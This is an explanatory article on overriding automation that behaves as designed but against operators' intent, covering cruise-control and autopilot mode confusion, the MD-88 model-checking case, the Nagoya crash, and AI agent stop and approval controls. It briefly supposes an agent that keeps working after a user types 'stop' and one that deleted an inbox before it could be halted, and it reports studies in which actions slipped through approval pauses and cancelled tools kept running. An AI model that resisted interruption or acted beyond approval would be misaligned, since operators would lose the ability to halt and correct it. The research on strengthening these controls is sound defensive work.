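# Overriding an AI system that works as designed but acts against its operator's intent

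## What it means to override a system that is working correctly

An automated system carries out a task without a person directing every step. An autopilot holds an altitude, for example, and cruise control holds a speed. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools such as a command line or an email account, which it uses to carry out jobs on a computer. The operator is the person or organisation in charge of the system while it is in use. An override is an action the operator takes to prevail over what the system is doing. Operators override machines that have broken down, but they also have to override machines that are working as their builders specified when they want something else. This problem has been documented longest in aviation and most recently in AI agents.

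A car's cruise control can work as designed and still act against the driver's intent. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a drive Degani took on a rainy night. He set the cruise control to about 40 miles per hour to match the traffic. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was still engaged. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal, meaning to glide down the ramp and turn slowly into an intersection. The cruise control "kicked in" when the car slowed to just below 40. The jolt made him lose control of the car, and it sped into the intersection, which was empty at that hour.

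No part of the car had failed. Pressing the gas pedal suspends this kind of cruise control without cancelling it, and the system resumes holding the stored speed once the car has slowed to it.

### Faults, conflicts and resistance

Degani's car was working as designed but against its operator's wishes, and a mechanic would have found nothing to repair. A stuck throttle would have felt much the same to the driver, but in that case the car would have been broken. A system can also resist its operator by acting in ways that keep an intervention from succeeding, such as working around a stop command.

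An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, compares the computer to the Golem of Jewish legend because it follows its program whether or not the result is what its users want. Aircraft designers have often used this fact to defend their systems. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) report that when they confronted designers with evidence of trouble between pilots and automation, one reply was that the system had "performed as designed". That reply can be true without solving the problem. Woods and Sarter attribute such cases to a breakdown in coordination between pilots and automation, rather than to human error or machine failure, and they see no progress in shifting the blame from the pilot to the designer. Several things have to go wrong together for such a breakdown to occur.

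Some systems limit their operators on purpose. An airliner's automation may change its own behaviour to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe condition. The pilot may experience this as resistance, but the automation is working as designed because its builders specified that behaviour.

For a car or an airliner, an engineer can usually tell whether the system worked as designed by comparing what happened with the specification. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) bases its analysis on a requirements document that defines every permissible run of the system. An AI model has no such document. Developers train it on examples and feedback, and they may publish an account of the behaviour they intend, but nobody has written down what the model will do for every input. Suppose an agent carries on with a job after its user has typed "stop". The developer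 may call this a fault, because the training should have made the model obey. But the model may have done what its training rewarded, which was finishing jobs, in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Or the training may have produced a tendency to resist interruption. The record of the session could look identical in all three cases, and there is no specification that would show which one occurred.

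### Modes, and how people lose track of them

Degani was caught out by a mode, a setting or state that determines how a system responds to a given input. Lifting a foot off the gas pedal keeps slowing the car if the cruise control is off, but slows it only to the set speed if the cruise control is engaged. Andre and Degani give a simpler example, a universal remote control that doesn't show which mode is active. A viewer who has pressed "VCR" to start a film and then hits "mute" to take a phone call gets no response, because in that mode the remote sends no commands to the television.

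*Categorization of Action Slips*, by the psychologist Donald Norman (1981), includes the resulting mistake, called a "mode error", in a general account of human error. Norman writes that the name came from computer text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. People kept typing text into command mode and commands into text mode. He mentions automatic pilots and digital watches as devices with the same weakness. In a mode error, the person forms a sensible intention and carries it out correctly but has misread the situation.

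A text editor of that period changed mode only when its user did something. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that the classic idea no longer covered airliners of the following decade. The flight management system, the computer that flies a route the pilots have programmed, can change mode without a new instruction when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to protect the aircraft, so a pilot can now make an error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods used the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track and anticipate what such a system does.

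Mode confusion and automation surprise are also easy to mix up. Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode the system is in. An automation surprise is an event in which the system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Degani was confused for miles before he was surprised. Bredereke and Lankenau show the same delay in a toy example, a machine with four modes whose user knows of only three. The user's belief about the mode becomes wrong at the second input, but the machine's output does not differ from what the user expects until the fourth. Operators can also be surprised without being confused about the mode. A driver who knows that the cruise control is engaged, but has never learned that it resumes by itself, would be just as surprised as Degani was.

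The literature has not always distinguished the terms. Andre and Degani called "automation surprises" an ill-defined phrase in common use. Seven years later, Bredereke and Lankenau still found it "surprisingly unclear" what a mode confusion is. They defined it as behaviour that does not match the user's mental model, which is broader than the definition above.

A mental model is the operator's own picture of how the system works and what it will do next. Bredereke and Lankenau, who credit this sense of the term to Norman, stress that mental models are unstable, because people learn and forget, and during a task they use only the part of their knowledge that seems relevant. Someone who could explain cruise control perfectly when not driving may not have that knowledge in mind on an exit ramp.

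Earl Wiener, who studied pilots at work, became known for three questions pilots ask about automation: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? His 1989 NASA report, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, dealt with crews flying the Boeing 757, an early airliner with a highly automated cockpit. According to a UC San Diego lecture slide, pilots have to construct the answers to these questions from their mental models. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question: how did we get into that mode? By 1998 they had identified the conditions in which surprises are most likely: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

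### The steps of an override

To override a working system, the operator has to notice the conflict, understand what the system is doing, decide to intervene, find and use the right control, have the action take effect in time, and repair what the system has already done. The override fails if any one of these steps fails.

**Noticing** a mistake, Norman argues, requires feedback that lets people compare what they expected with what happened, and the two must differ. Operators who misunderstand the machine can therefore have the relevant information in view and still notice nothing, as long as its behaviour happens to match their expectations. Woods and Sarter write that pilots generally discover a misunderstanding from the movement of the aircraft rather than from the displays. By then the aircraft may already have flown through the altitude where it should have levelled off, which leaves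 the crew less time to respond.

**Understanding** can be impossible even for an expert. Andre and Degani note that the cruise control's switches are in the same position whether the system is on with no speed set or engaged while the driver overrides it with the gas pedal. Even a driver who knew the design completely would have to remember which state the system was in to know whether the car would keep slowing down or pick up at 40. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) treat detecting an event and making sense of it as separate functions that a display must support, and argue that no response can follow without the sense-making. That is a little too strong for the simplest controls, since a brake pedal works whatever the reason for the car's speed and a driver needs to understand very little to use it.

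The operator must then decide whether to intervene, knowing that the automation may be compensating for a problem they have not noticed. Woods and Sarter describe autopilots that silently compensate for uneven lift caused by ice or engine trouble until they near the limit of what they can correct. A crew that takes over at that point must control an aircraft already in difficulty and may be unprepared to do so. Taking over earlier leaves more room to recover, but the operator gives up help they may need.

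The operator then needs the right control. Woods and Sarter collected remarks from pilots, including "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and a complaint that there must be some way to get it to do what they want. Using the wrong control can leave the operator and the machine working against each other. This happened at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, where conflicting actions by the crew and autopilot contributed to the crash of a China Airlines Airbus, according to a US government notice on GovInfo.

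Even the right control has to work in time. An AI agent can delete files or messages faster than a person can read what it is doing, and one user's agent deleted an inbox before the user could stop it.

**Repair** comes last and depends on what the system has destroyed. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which typing "edit" while in command mode wiped out both the manuscript and the ability to undo the damage. Even a writer who noticed at once, understood what had happened and knew which command to use would still have lost the text.

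### Redirecting, overriding, disengaging and undoing

People use "override" for several different acts. The differences are clear in cruise control, because Andre and Degani map the state each act leaves the system in.

| What the driver does | What the cruise control does next | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a new set speed | Goes on controlling the car, at the new speed | Redirecting |
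| Presses the gas pedal | Stays engaged and resumes when the car slows to the set speed | Overriding without disengaging |
| Presses the brake | Stops controlling the car but keeps the set speed for the "resume" button | Disengaging, with the old target still stored |
| Turns the system off | Leaves speed entirely to the driver | Disengaging completely |

The table has no row for undoing because no button puts the car back at the top of the ramp. Undoing means reversing effects that have already occurred, and disengaging a system doesn't do that. Disengagement is one form of override. Other forms leave the automation ready to resume control, as pressing the gas pedal did, and this difference matters for safety.

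Aviation rules explicitly distinguish overriding an autopilot from disengaging it. The US regulation on autopilots, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a visual and an audible warning after the autopilot disengages. A separate clause forbids the autopilot to create a potential hazard when the crew applies force to override it. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), also has separate entries for overrides that disengage the autopilot automatically and overrides that do not. Some equipment offers the second kind as a convenience. Garmin's *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)* (2026) explains how a pilot can fly by hand for a while without disengaging the autopilot. During that time the display shows "CW" instead of the usual "AP", an indication that Degani's car lacked.

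Redirecting a system deserves more attention than it usually gets. Woods and Sarter criticise designs that offer only full automation or a complete manual takeover, which they liken to a colleague who says "either you do it or I'll do it". With such a design, an operator who sees that one part of the machine's solution is wrong must discard all its help to fix that part. Woods and Sarter would rather let people steer the automation while it continues.

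### How an AI agent runs, and where "stop" enters

An AI agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software around it. The harness passes instructions to the model, carries out the actions it requests and enforces permissions. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, the model reasons at each step, while the harness runs the commands, manages permissions and determines when the work is done. OpenAI has described Codex's workings in unusual detail.

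*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's surroundings and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

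During a session, the model works only from its context, the text in the current prompt. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once, and a long session can fill it. Codex then automatically performs context compaction, replacing the history with a shorter version that can lose details. If a user said at the start that the agent must ask before deleting anything, the model can follow that instruction only while some form of it remains in the context.

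Permission settings determine which actions the harness carries out at once and which need the user's approval first. They fit the definition of a mode, because the same request from the model has different results under different settings. Codex also describes these settings to the model in text, and if the user changes them partway through, the harness adds a message with the new rules. A separate restriction, the sandbox, limits which files and networks a command can reach. Bolin notes that it covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits, so an operator who believes that the sandbox contains the whole agent has a faulty mental model.

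A user's "stop" can enter this loop in more than one place. Vaughan (2026), in *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code*, reports that the interface submits user messages, approvals and interrupts to the harness as distinct operations. A typed "stop" is a message, so it has no effect until the harness puts it into a prompt and the model acts on it. The model reads nothing while a command is running. In the basic loop that Bolin describes, a new message starts a new turn after the previous one has ended, so it does little to help a user cut the current turn short. A harness can insert the message sooner, between two tool calls, but the model still has to act on it.

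An interrupt is an out-of-band stop sent to the harness, so it does not depend on the model reading and obeying a message. Because the harness is conventional software, its developers can specify and test what the interrupt does, though they must still decide what happens to a command that has already started. When a user refuses consent at an approval step, the harness blocks only that action, and the model may propose another. If the harness stops responding, the user can end the program or switch off the machine it runs on, but this will not recall an email the agent has already sent.

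## Formal models: how mode confusion arises and how it can be found before use

Degani's cruise control surprised him only after a particular sequence of events, and test drivers could try many sequences without finding that one. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have searched for such sequences by calculation, which a designer can do before anyone drives or flies the machine.

An analyst describes the system as a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for how events move the system from one state to another. A cruise control might have the states "off", "holding speed" and "overridden by the pedal", and lifting a foot off the pedal would move it from the last state back to "holding speed". The analyst then writes a second state machine for the operator's mental model, gives both machines the same events and looks for a point where they no longer match. If the number of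 states is finite, a program called a model checker can check every possible sequence of events. When it finds a mismatch, it prints the events that led to it.

### The MD-88 "kill-the-capture" case

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this method to an autopilot that had already surprised an airline crew. The crew was one of 22 that flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators for a NASA study. The researchers observed five altitude deviations, and Rushby retells one of them from a 1995 account by Palmer.

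The autopilot's "pitch mode" determines whether and how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD it climbs at a set rate, in IAS it climbs at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed, and in ALT HLD it holds its altitude. The pilot can also arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a target altitude set on a dial. Without capture, an aircraft in VERT SPD or IAS climbs indefinitely. Another pitch mode, ALT CAP, levels the aircraft off smoothly. The autopilot enters ALT CAP by itself when capture is armed and the aircraft gets close to the target altitude, and in doing so it disarms capture.

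The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot switched itself to ALT CAP, and a tenth of a second after that he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into VERT SPD with capture disarmed, so it would not level the aircraft off at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed ALT HLD, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding.

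Capture had armed, but the autopilot had then disarmed it. A second earlier, the same turn of the wheel would have changed only the rate of climb. The only sign that the aircraft had become vulnerable was that the word "ALT" had disappeared from a window of the mode display.

### The model and its rules

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables. The variable `pitch_mode` can be `vert_speed`, `ias`, `alt_cap` or `alt_hold`, and `capture_armed` is either true or false. He left out the altitude, the airspeed and the dial settings, because he needed to know only whether the aircraft was close to the target or had reached it. The rules are short:

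- **IAS, VSPD and HLD:** the pilot selects a pitch mode, and `pitch_mode` takes that value.
- **ALT CAPTURE:** the pilot presses the capture button, which arms capture if it was off and disarms it if it was on.
- **near:** the aircraft approaches the target. If capture is armed, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_cap` and `capture_armed` becomes false.
- **arrived:** the aircraft reaches the target. If `pitch_mode` is `alt_cap`, it becomes `alt_hold`. If capture is still armed, the autopilot disarms it and goes to `alt_hold` directly.

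The pilot's mental model needs only one variable, `ideal_capture`. The capture button switches it on and off, reaching the target switches it off, and coming near the target does not change it. A pilot with this model thinks that pitch modes control how the aircraft climbs and that capture controls where the climb ends. This simplification is sensible, and it is harmless as long as the autopilot behaves as if it were true.

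The real autopilot is going to level off if capture is armed or if it is already in ALT CAP. Machine and mental model therefore agree when this condition holds:

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

Rushby gave the rules and the condition to Murφ, a program from Stanford University that tries the rules in every order. In 0.24 seconds, on a desktop computer of the 1990s, it printed this sequence:

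| Event | pitch_mode | capture_armed | ideal_capture | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vert_speed | false | false | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | vert_speed | true | true | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the target | alt_cap | false | true | Yes, because of ALT CAP |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vert_speed | false | true | No |

These are the essential steps of what happened in the simulator. The pilot expects the aircraft to level off, but the autopilot will keep it climbing without limit.

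### Repairing the design

Leveson and Palmer had earlier examined a formal description of the same autopilot by hand and proposed a repair that keeps capture armed during ALT CAP and disarms it only when the aircraft enters ALT HLD. Rushby made this change, ran the search again, and found a new disagreement. A pilot who armed capture and then pressed ALT HLD to pause the climb would now disarm capture without meaning to.

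Rushby decided that ALT HLD should suspend capture without cancelling it, and changed the rule back. The next search found a disagreement when the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel, just after the autopilot has entered ALT CAP. Capture is then off, but the aircraft keeps levelling off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP, though he did not think the best solution was obvious. After that change, the search found no disagreement in any of the seven states that the repaired design can reach: VERT SPD, IAS and ALT HLD, each with capture on or off, and ALT CAP with capture on.

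The search's results on the repairs are better evidence for the method than its original discovery, which only confirmed the kill-the-capture problem that NASA's crews had already exposed. The ALT HLD problem was in a proposed design, and two specialists who examined that design by hand had not reported it, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real MD-88, so his later findings do not show that the aircraft had those faults.

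He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule, "whoops", that can flip `ideal_capture` at any moment. Disagreements then appeared everywhere. He removed the ones that mattered by adding a light that shows whether capture is armed and having the pilot check it before every action. The pilot could still be wrong between actions, but would never act on the mistake. This result assumes that the pilot looks at the light every time, which real pilots may not do.

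### When does the operator know enough?

*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) sets out a way to decide how much operators need to know about a machine for a given task. Its first example is a machine with five states. The machine starts in state 1, and the user presses a button. If condition C1 is true, the machine goes to state 2 and then directly to state 5. If C1 is false, it goes to state 3 and then to state 5, either directly or through state 4, depending on condition C2.

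If the task is only to reach state 5, the button always works, so the user can ignore both conditions and all the states in between. But if the task is to reach state 5 by way of state 3, the button works only when C1 is false. The user must then know that C1 matters, and the display must show whether it is true, because neither is enough alone. C2 can stay hidden in both tasks.

To test a larger system, the analyst builds a composite machine in which each state pairs the real machine's state with the state the user thinks it is in. An event updates both halves of the pair, unless neither the display nor the user's model includes the event, in which case the user's half stays the same. The analyst then looks for bad pairs. In an error state, the two halves disagree about something that matters for the task. In a blocking state, the real machine can make a move that is missing from the user's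 model. Bredereke and Lankenau list one more type from Degani and Heymann's work, the "augmenting" state, in which the user's model contains a move that the real machine will not make. The composite machine must also be unambiguous. If what the user sees as one event can lead to two outcomes that differ for the task, the user's model is too coarse.

Degani and colleagues applied this to the autopilot of another airliner, using data from extensive simulator flights. When this autopilot starts levelling off, it stores the altitude at which it started. If the pilot then dials in a new target on the far side of that stored altitude, the autopilot drops the capture and keeps climbing or descending without limit. It will capture a new target on the near side. Suppose an aircraft began levelling off at 26,000 feet and is now climbing through 26,500. The autopilot would capture a new target of 26,200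 feet but not one of 25,800, and no display shows the stored altitude of 26,000. The training manual described a simpler rule, under which any target behind the aircraft's current altitude cancels the capture. In the composite machine, moving the altitude dial can therefore lead from one state to two different outcomes, and the pilot cannot tell which will follow.

Pilots had run into this in service. One crew told NASA's confidential reporting system that they were climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000 while the autopilot was levelling off. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice, and had reached 28,500 feet when the controller asked for their altitude.

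Designers can also use the same reasoning to find the smallest display that gives users the information they need. Degani and colleagues describe a machine with three buttons and four states, which the user must never let enter state 4. One button is always safe. Whether the other two are safe depends on the current state, but the display only needs to show whether the machine is in state 1 or in one of states 2 and 3.

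### Design features that invite mode confusion

Nancy Leveson's group, whose research produced the MD-88 repair, instead collected design features that tend to cause mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists six: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, limits on the operator's authority, unintended side effects and lack of appropriate feedback. An analyst can look for these in a specification without first guessing what operators believe. The MD-88 had several. The switch to ALT CAP was an indirect mode change, because the pilot had not commanded it, and turning the wheel had the unintended side effect of cancelling the level-off.

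Rodriguez and colleagues built an imaginary flight management system, loosely based on that of the MD-11 airliner, to show how such features appear. If a descending aircraft is above its speed limit when it is 750 feet from the altitude where the limit begins, the system levels it off until it has slowed down. A message about the speed limit appears, but the mode display stays the same, so the pilots have no direct way of knowing that the automation has changed mode.

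Their example of inconsistent behaviour is two messages that look like a matching pair. "ADD DRAG" means that the aircraft is too fast and the pilot must extend the speed brakes. "REDUCE DRAG" means that the aircraft is too slow, but the pilot doesn't need to do anything because the system will add thrust if the speed falls further. A pilot who has learned whether one message requires action will reasonably assume the same of the other.

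In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review studies that automated this kind of search. In one, Campos and Harrison checked an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a vein. They required that one of three messages appear on the top line of the screen whenever the pump was delivering medicine. Model checking showed that pressing a certain function key replaced the message while the medicine kept flowing. Campos and Harrison also checked a syringe pump with 54 interface states and proved that the user could get from any state to any other. This kind of proof is directly relevant to overriding because it rules out states that the user cannot leave.

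Finding one of Leveson's features does not prove that anyone will be confused. Bolton and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis does not account for what the operator knows. A well-trained pilot may cope with an indirect mode change every day. The list helps in deciding where to look, but human factors specialists still have to judge what they find.

### Four causes of confusion

Bredereke and Lankenau classify mode confusions by what has gone wrong between the machine and the operator's mind. They name four causes:

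- **Wrong knowledge.** The operator has learned something false about the machine, as pilots would have done from the manual with the simplified capture rule.
- **Wrong simplification.** The operator knows the relevant fact but has left it out of the working picture used for the task at hand.
- **Wrong observation.** A signal is too faint, or the operator is too busy to take it in. A pilot who doesn't notice the word "ALT" disappearing belongs here.
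- **Wrong processing.** The operator has the right rules in mind but loses track of the current state, as Degani did when he forgot the cruise control.

One event can have more than one possible cause. The captain in the simulator may never have learned that ALT CAP disarms capture, or he may have known it but not noticed the change to ALT CAP, which came a tenth of a second before he turned the wheel. Better training would help only in the first case, while changing the design so that the wheel cannot cancel the level-off would help in both.

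Bredereke and Lankenau also disagree with earlier researchers about what counts as a match between machine and mental model. Most had required the two to be equivalent, which Bredereke and Lankenau think is too strict. They give the example of a telephone. Someone who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and would be surprised if the phone produced no tone or began to ring itself. On their definition, the machine must do nothing that the mental model excludes and must not refuse anything that the model requires. If the model allows several outcomes, the machine may produce any of them.

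Bredereke and Lankenau tried this on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair that can steer around obstacles by itself. Obstacle avoidance takes effect without the driver switching it on, and the driver may not notice. After the wheelchair goes around an obstacle, a driver who is still pushing the joystick forward would be surprised to be heading in a new direction. The designers therefore made the wheelchair return to its original heading if the joystick has not moved. This removes one surprise but adds another mode, because "forward" on the joystick sometimes means the direction the wheelchair is pointing and sometimes the direction it was pointing before the detour. Automated analysis of the whole obstacle-avoidance behaviour revealed several mode confusion problems, which the researchers then resolved.

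### How much a clean result is worth

A search that finds no disagreement has covered everything in the model, but the analyst has to leave a lot out of the model to keep the number of states finite. Each added component multiplies the number of combinations, and quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, are especially hard to include. Bolton and colleagues reported that the methods of the time could handle no more than about half a dozen such quantities. Rushby got around this by making his model deliberately loose. It allows the aircraft to reach its target before it comes near it, which is physically impossible. If a model that permits too much shows no disagreement, a stricter one won't either. However, some of the disagreements the looser model does show may be impossible in reality, and the analyst has to rule those out.

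Rushby argues that exploring every state of a simplified model generally finds more problems than partially testing the real system. His evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols. Whether this holds for people and machines together is less certain, because the half of the model that represents the operator's mental model is a guess. Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, and Bolton and colleagues cite Norman's observation that real mental models are incomplete and have no firm boundaries. Operators also miss things for reasons that no state machine represents. Hourizi and Johnson, whose criticism Bredereke and Lankenau report, argue that people tend to notice what confirms the mode they already believe the machine is in.

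Rushby replies that the exact content of the guess rarely matters. In a passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, he says that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". If every plausible model is inaccurate, it is enough to test one of them. This argument is persuasive when a search finds a problem, but less so when it finds nothing, because an operator with a different and equally reasonable model might still be surprised. As a partial remedy, Denis Javaux started from everything the operator needs to know, let the rarely used parts fade, and showed that the remaining knowledge could produce mode confusion with an autopilot under unusual conditions.

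There are also fewer recorded cases of formal models finding problems before use than the theory would suggest. Rushby started from a known incident. In later work he and his colleagues showed that a model checker could detect a fault in the Airbus A320's speed protection, but that fault was also already known. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, applied formal models to that aircraft after two fatal crashes. Bolton and colleagues note that designers of such interfaces do not normally build formal models. The method can find real flaws, and Rushby's repairs and the wheelchair suggest that it can do so early, but there is little evidence about how many surprises it would prevent if manufacturers used it routinely.

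### What can be modelled in an AI agent

An analyst can describe the permission settings, message queues and stop controls in an AI agent's harness as state machines. Some developers already do. In *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, a session goes from pending to running, can move back and forth between running and paused, and ends as stopped, completed or failed. A stop is final, but it takes effect only when the agent's code reaches the next checkpoint between actions, because killing the code partway through could leave data half changed. A user who expects the agent to stop immediately has a mental model that omits the interval before the checkpoint. *Faramesh* (2026) treats permissions similarly. The system permits, denies or defers each proposed action, and denies the action if it cannot produce a valid record of a decision.

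*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns 30 decisions that a harness builder has to make into 83 testable clauses. For example, after accepting a stop, the harness must start no new tool and send no new request to the model. It must deliver a message typed during work in exactly one request, and it must check prohibitions before it considers the permission mode. In Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, 56 of the clauses had passing tests and 15 were unresolved or false. The rule about starting nothing new after a stop had passed its tests. But when Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, in all three trials the harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", although the command ran to the end and took effect. Anyone who relied on that record would have been wrong about the state of the machine.

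Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined six software frameworks that developers use to build agents. Khan first worked out what a reasonable operator would expect from the names of the controls and from their documentation, and stated it as four clauses:

- While the agent waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes place.
- A rejected action never takes place.
- When the agent resumes, it does not repeat an action it has already completed.
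- Once the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing further happens.

Like Rushby's `ideal_capture`, these clauses record what the operator believes so that an analyst can compare it with what the machine does. None of the six frameworks satisfied all the clauses. Five can ask for approval before an action, but if the agent requests several actions at once and one needs approval, all five pause that one and carry on with the others. An email may already have gone out by the time the user clicks "reject".

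Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions that LangGraph had scheduled alongside the approval request took place during the pause, and none of the 694 that it had scheduled for later did. Someone who knows the schedule can therefore predict exactly which actions will run during the pause, but the operator normally doesn't know it. In three of the frameworks, cancelling a tool written in one way stopped it cleanly, but the same tool running on a separate thread finished its work after the framework had reported the cancellation. This is the problem of condition C1 again, because the outcome of pressing a button depends on a fact that the display does not show.

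To fix this, Khan built a gate outside the framework, required every action to pass through it, and checked a model of the gate with up to 75 million states. The gate blocked all the violations Khan had measured. The guarantee covers only actions that go through the gate, and Khan used testing rather than proof to link the checked model to the running code. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, supports the decision to verify the gate. It recommends concentrating verification on the code that enforces permissions, since this can protect a system even when its other parts can't be trusted.

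Building such models used to require a specialist, but AI has made part of the work easier. According to *Specula* (2026), coding agents can now write formal models of real software that run properly and reproduce known bugs. They are weaker at choosing what to leave out and at working out which conditions should always hold. Those were the important decisions in Rushby's analysis, where he left out the altitude and wrote the one-line condition for agreement.

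The AI model is much harder to describe formally. Degani and colleagues assume a deterministic machine, which always responds to the same event in the same state in the same way. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) tell analysts to ask how much an AI component's output varies when the input is the same, and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. The assumption of determinism would rule out both questions. The paper offers a checklist for thinking through failures, not a state machine.

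An analyst can still include the model in a formal description by allowing it to request any action at any time. This is an extreme form of Rushby's loose modelling, and it works well for stop controls, because if the harness blocks every action after a stop, the model's choices don't matter. It doesn't help with finding what will surprise users. A user who expects that the agent might do anything would never be wrong, by Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, but would also have no idea what was coming. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, directly compares them with pilots surprised by cockpit automation, and adds that an agent's range of possible actions is broader and harder to anticipate.

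Researchers can measure the model's choices. Khan gave several models ten tasks designed to make the approval gap possible, with 100 runs of each. GPT-4o requested the risky combination of actions in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, while a DeepSeek model never did so in 975 runs. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, an action slipped through the gap in 215 of 1,200 runs, and this happened every time a model requested the risky combination. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so they did not expose the gap. These rates are specific to the models and tasks tested, and a new model could change them even if the harness stayed the same. In 20 of 100 runs of one task, Claude looked up the information it needed but did not go ahead with the cancellation. Khan regards this caution as useful but notes that nothing in the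 framework enforces it.

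## Accident investigations: crews who could not regain control

The captain in NASA's simulator had enough height to recover by pressing one button, but crews close to the ground have had much less room. On 26 April 1994, during an approach to Nagoya, Japan, the crew of China Airlines Flight 140 struggled for half a minute against an autopilot that had not malfunctioned. They then switched it off, and the aircraft crashed less than a minute later.

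Investigators can describe in detail how a crew failed to regain control, because flight recorders preserve what the crew said and how the control surfaces moved, second by second. But investigators seldom examine flights where the crew switched off an autopilot that was doing something they did not want and then landed normally. Accident reports therefore leave out nearly all the successful overrides, and cannot be used to work out how often overrides succeed.

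### A hundred seconds at Nagoya

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), published by Japan's transport ministry, describes a night approach in good visibility, with the first officer flying the Airbus A300-600R by hand down the radio beam that leads to the runway. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the GO lever, which pilots use for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as a hand pulling the thrust back.

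The engines sped up, and the flight director, which computes the path for the pilots or the autopilot to follow, changed to GO AROUND mode. The captain noticed within seconds. He told the first officer that he had triggered the lever and said "disengage it", without making clear what "it" was. The aircraft levelled off above the correct descent path, and the first officer pushed the control column forward to return to it.

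Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one pilot engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot did this, or whether the other knew. The crew probably hoped to select LAND mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the descent path. But the flight director was still in GO AROUND, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too.

Two surfaces at the tail control whether an A300's nose goes up or down. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to a much larger surface called the stabiliser. The stabiliser's angle can also be adjusted, or trimmed, so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. Together the two surfaces have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabiliser one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevators one degree.

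The first officer's push overpowered the autopilots on the elevators, but they still controlled the stabiliser. As he held the elevators nose-down, the autopilots trimmed the stabiliser nose-up to restore the climb, moving it in about 18 seconds from -5.3 degrees to -12.3 degrees, close to its limit. For part of that time the two surfaces cancelled each other out. The first officer had also reduced thrust, and the aircraft began to descend towards the path he wanted, so his override seemed to be working even though it was making the aircraft steadily harder to control.

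The pilot probably tried to relieve the load on his arms. The voice recorder picked up three sounds that the commission took to be the trim switch on the control column. In manual flight this switch moves the stabiliser, but it does nothing while an autopilot is engaged.

Forty-four seconds after triggering the lever, the first officer disengaged the autopilots. Doing so half a minute earlier would probably have solved the problem. Now it stopped the autopilots from trimming further but left the stabiliser at -12.3 degrees, and he said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

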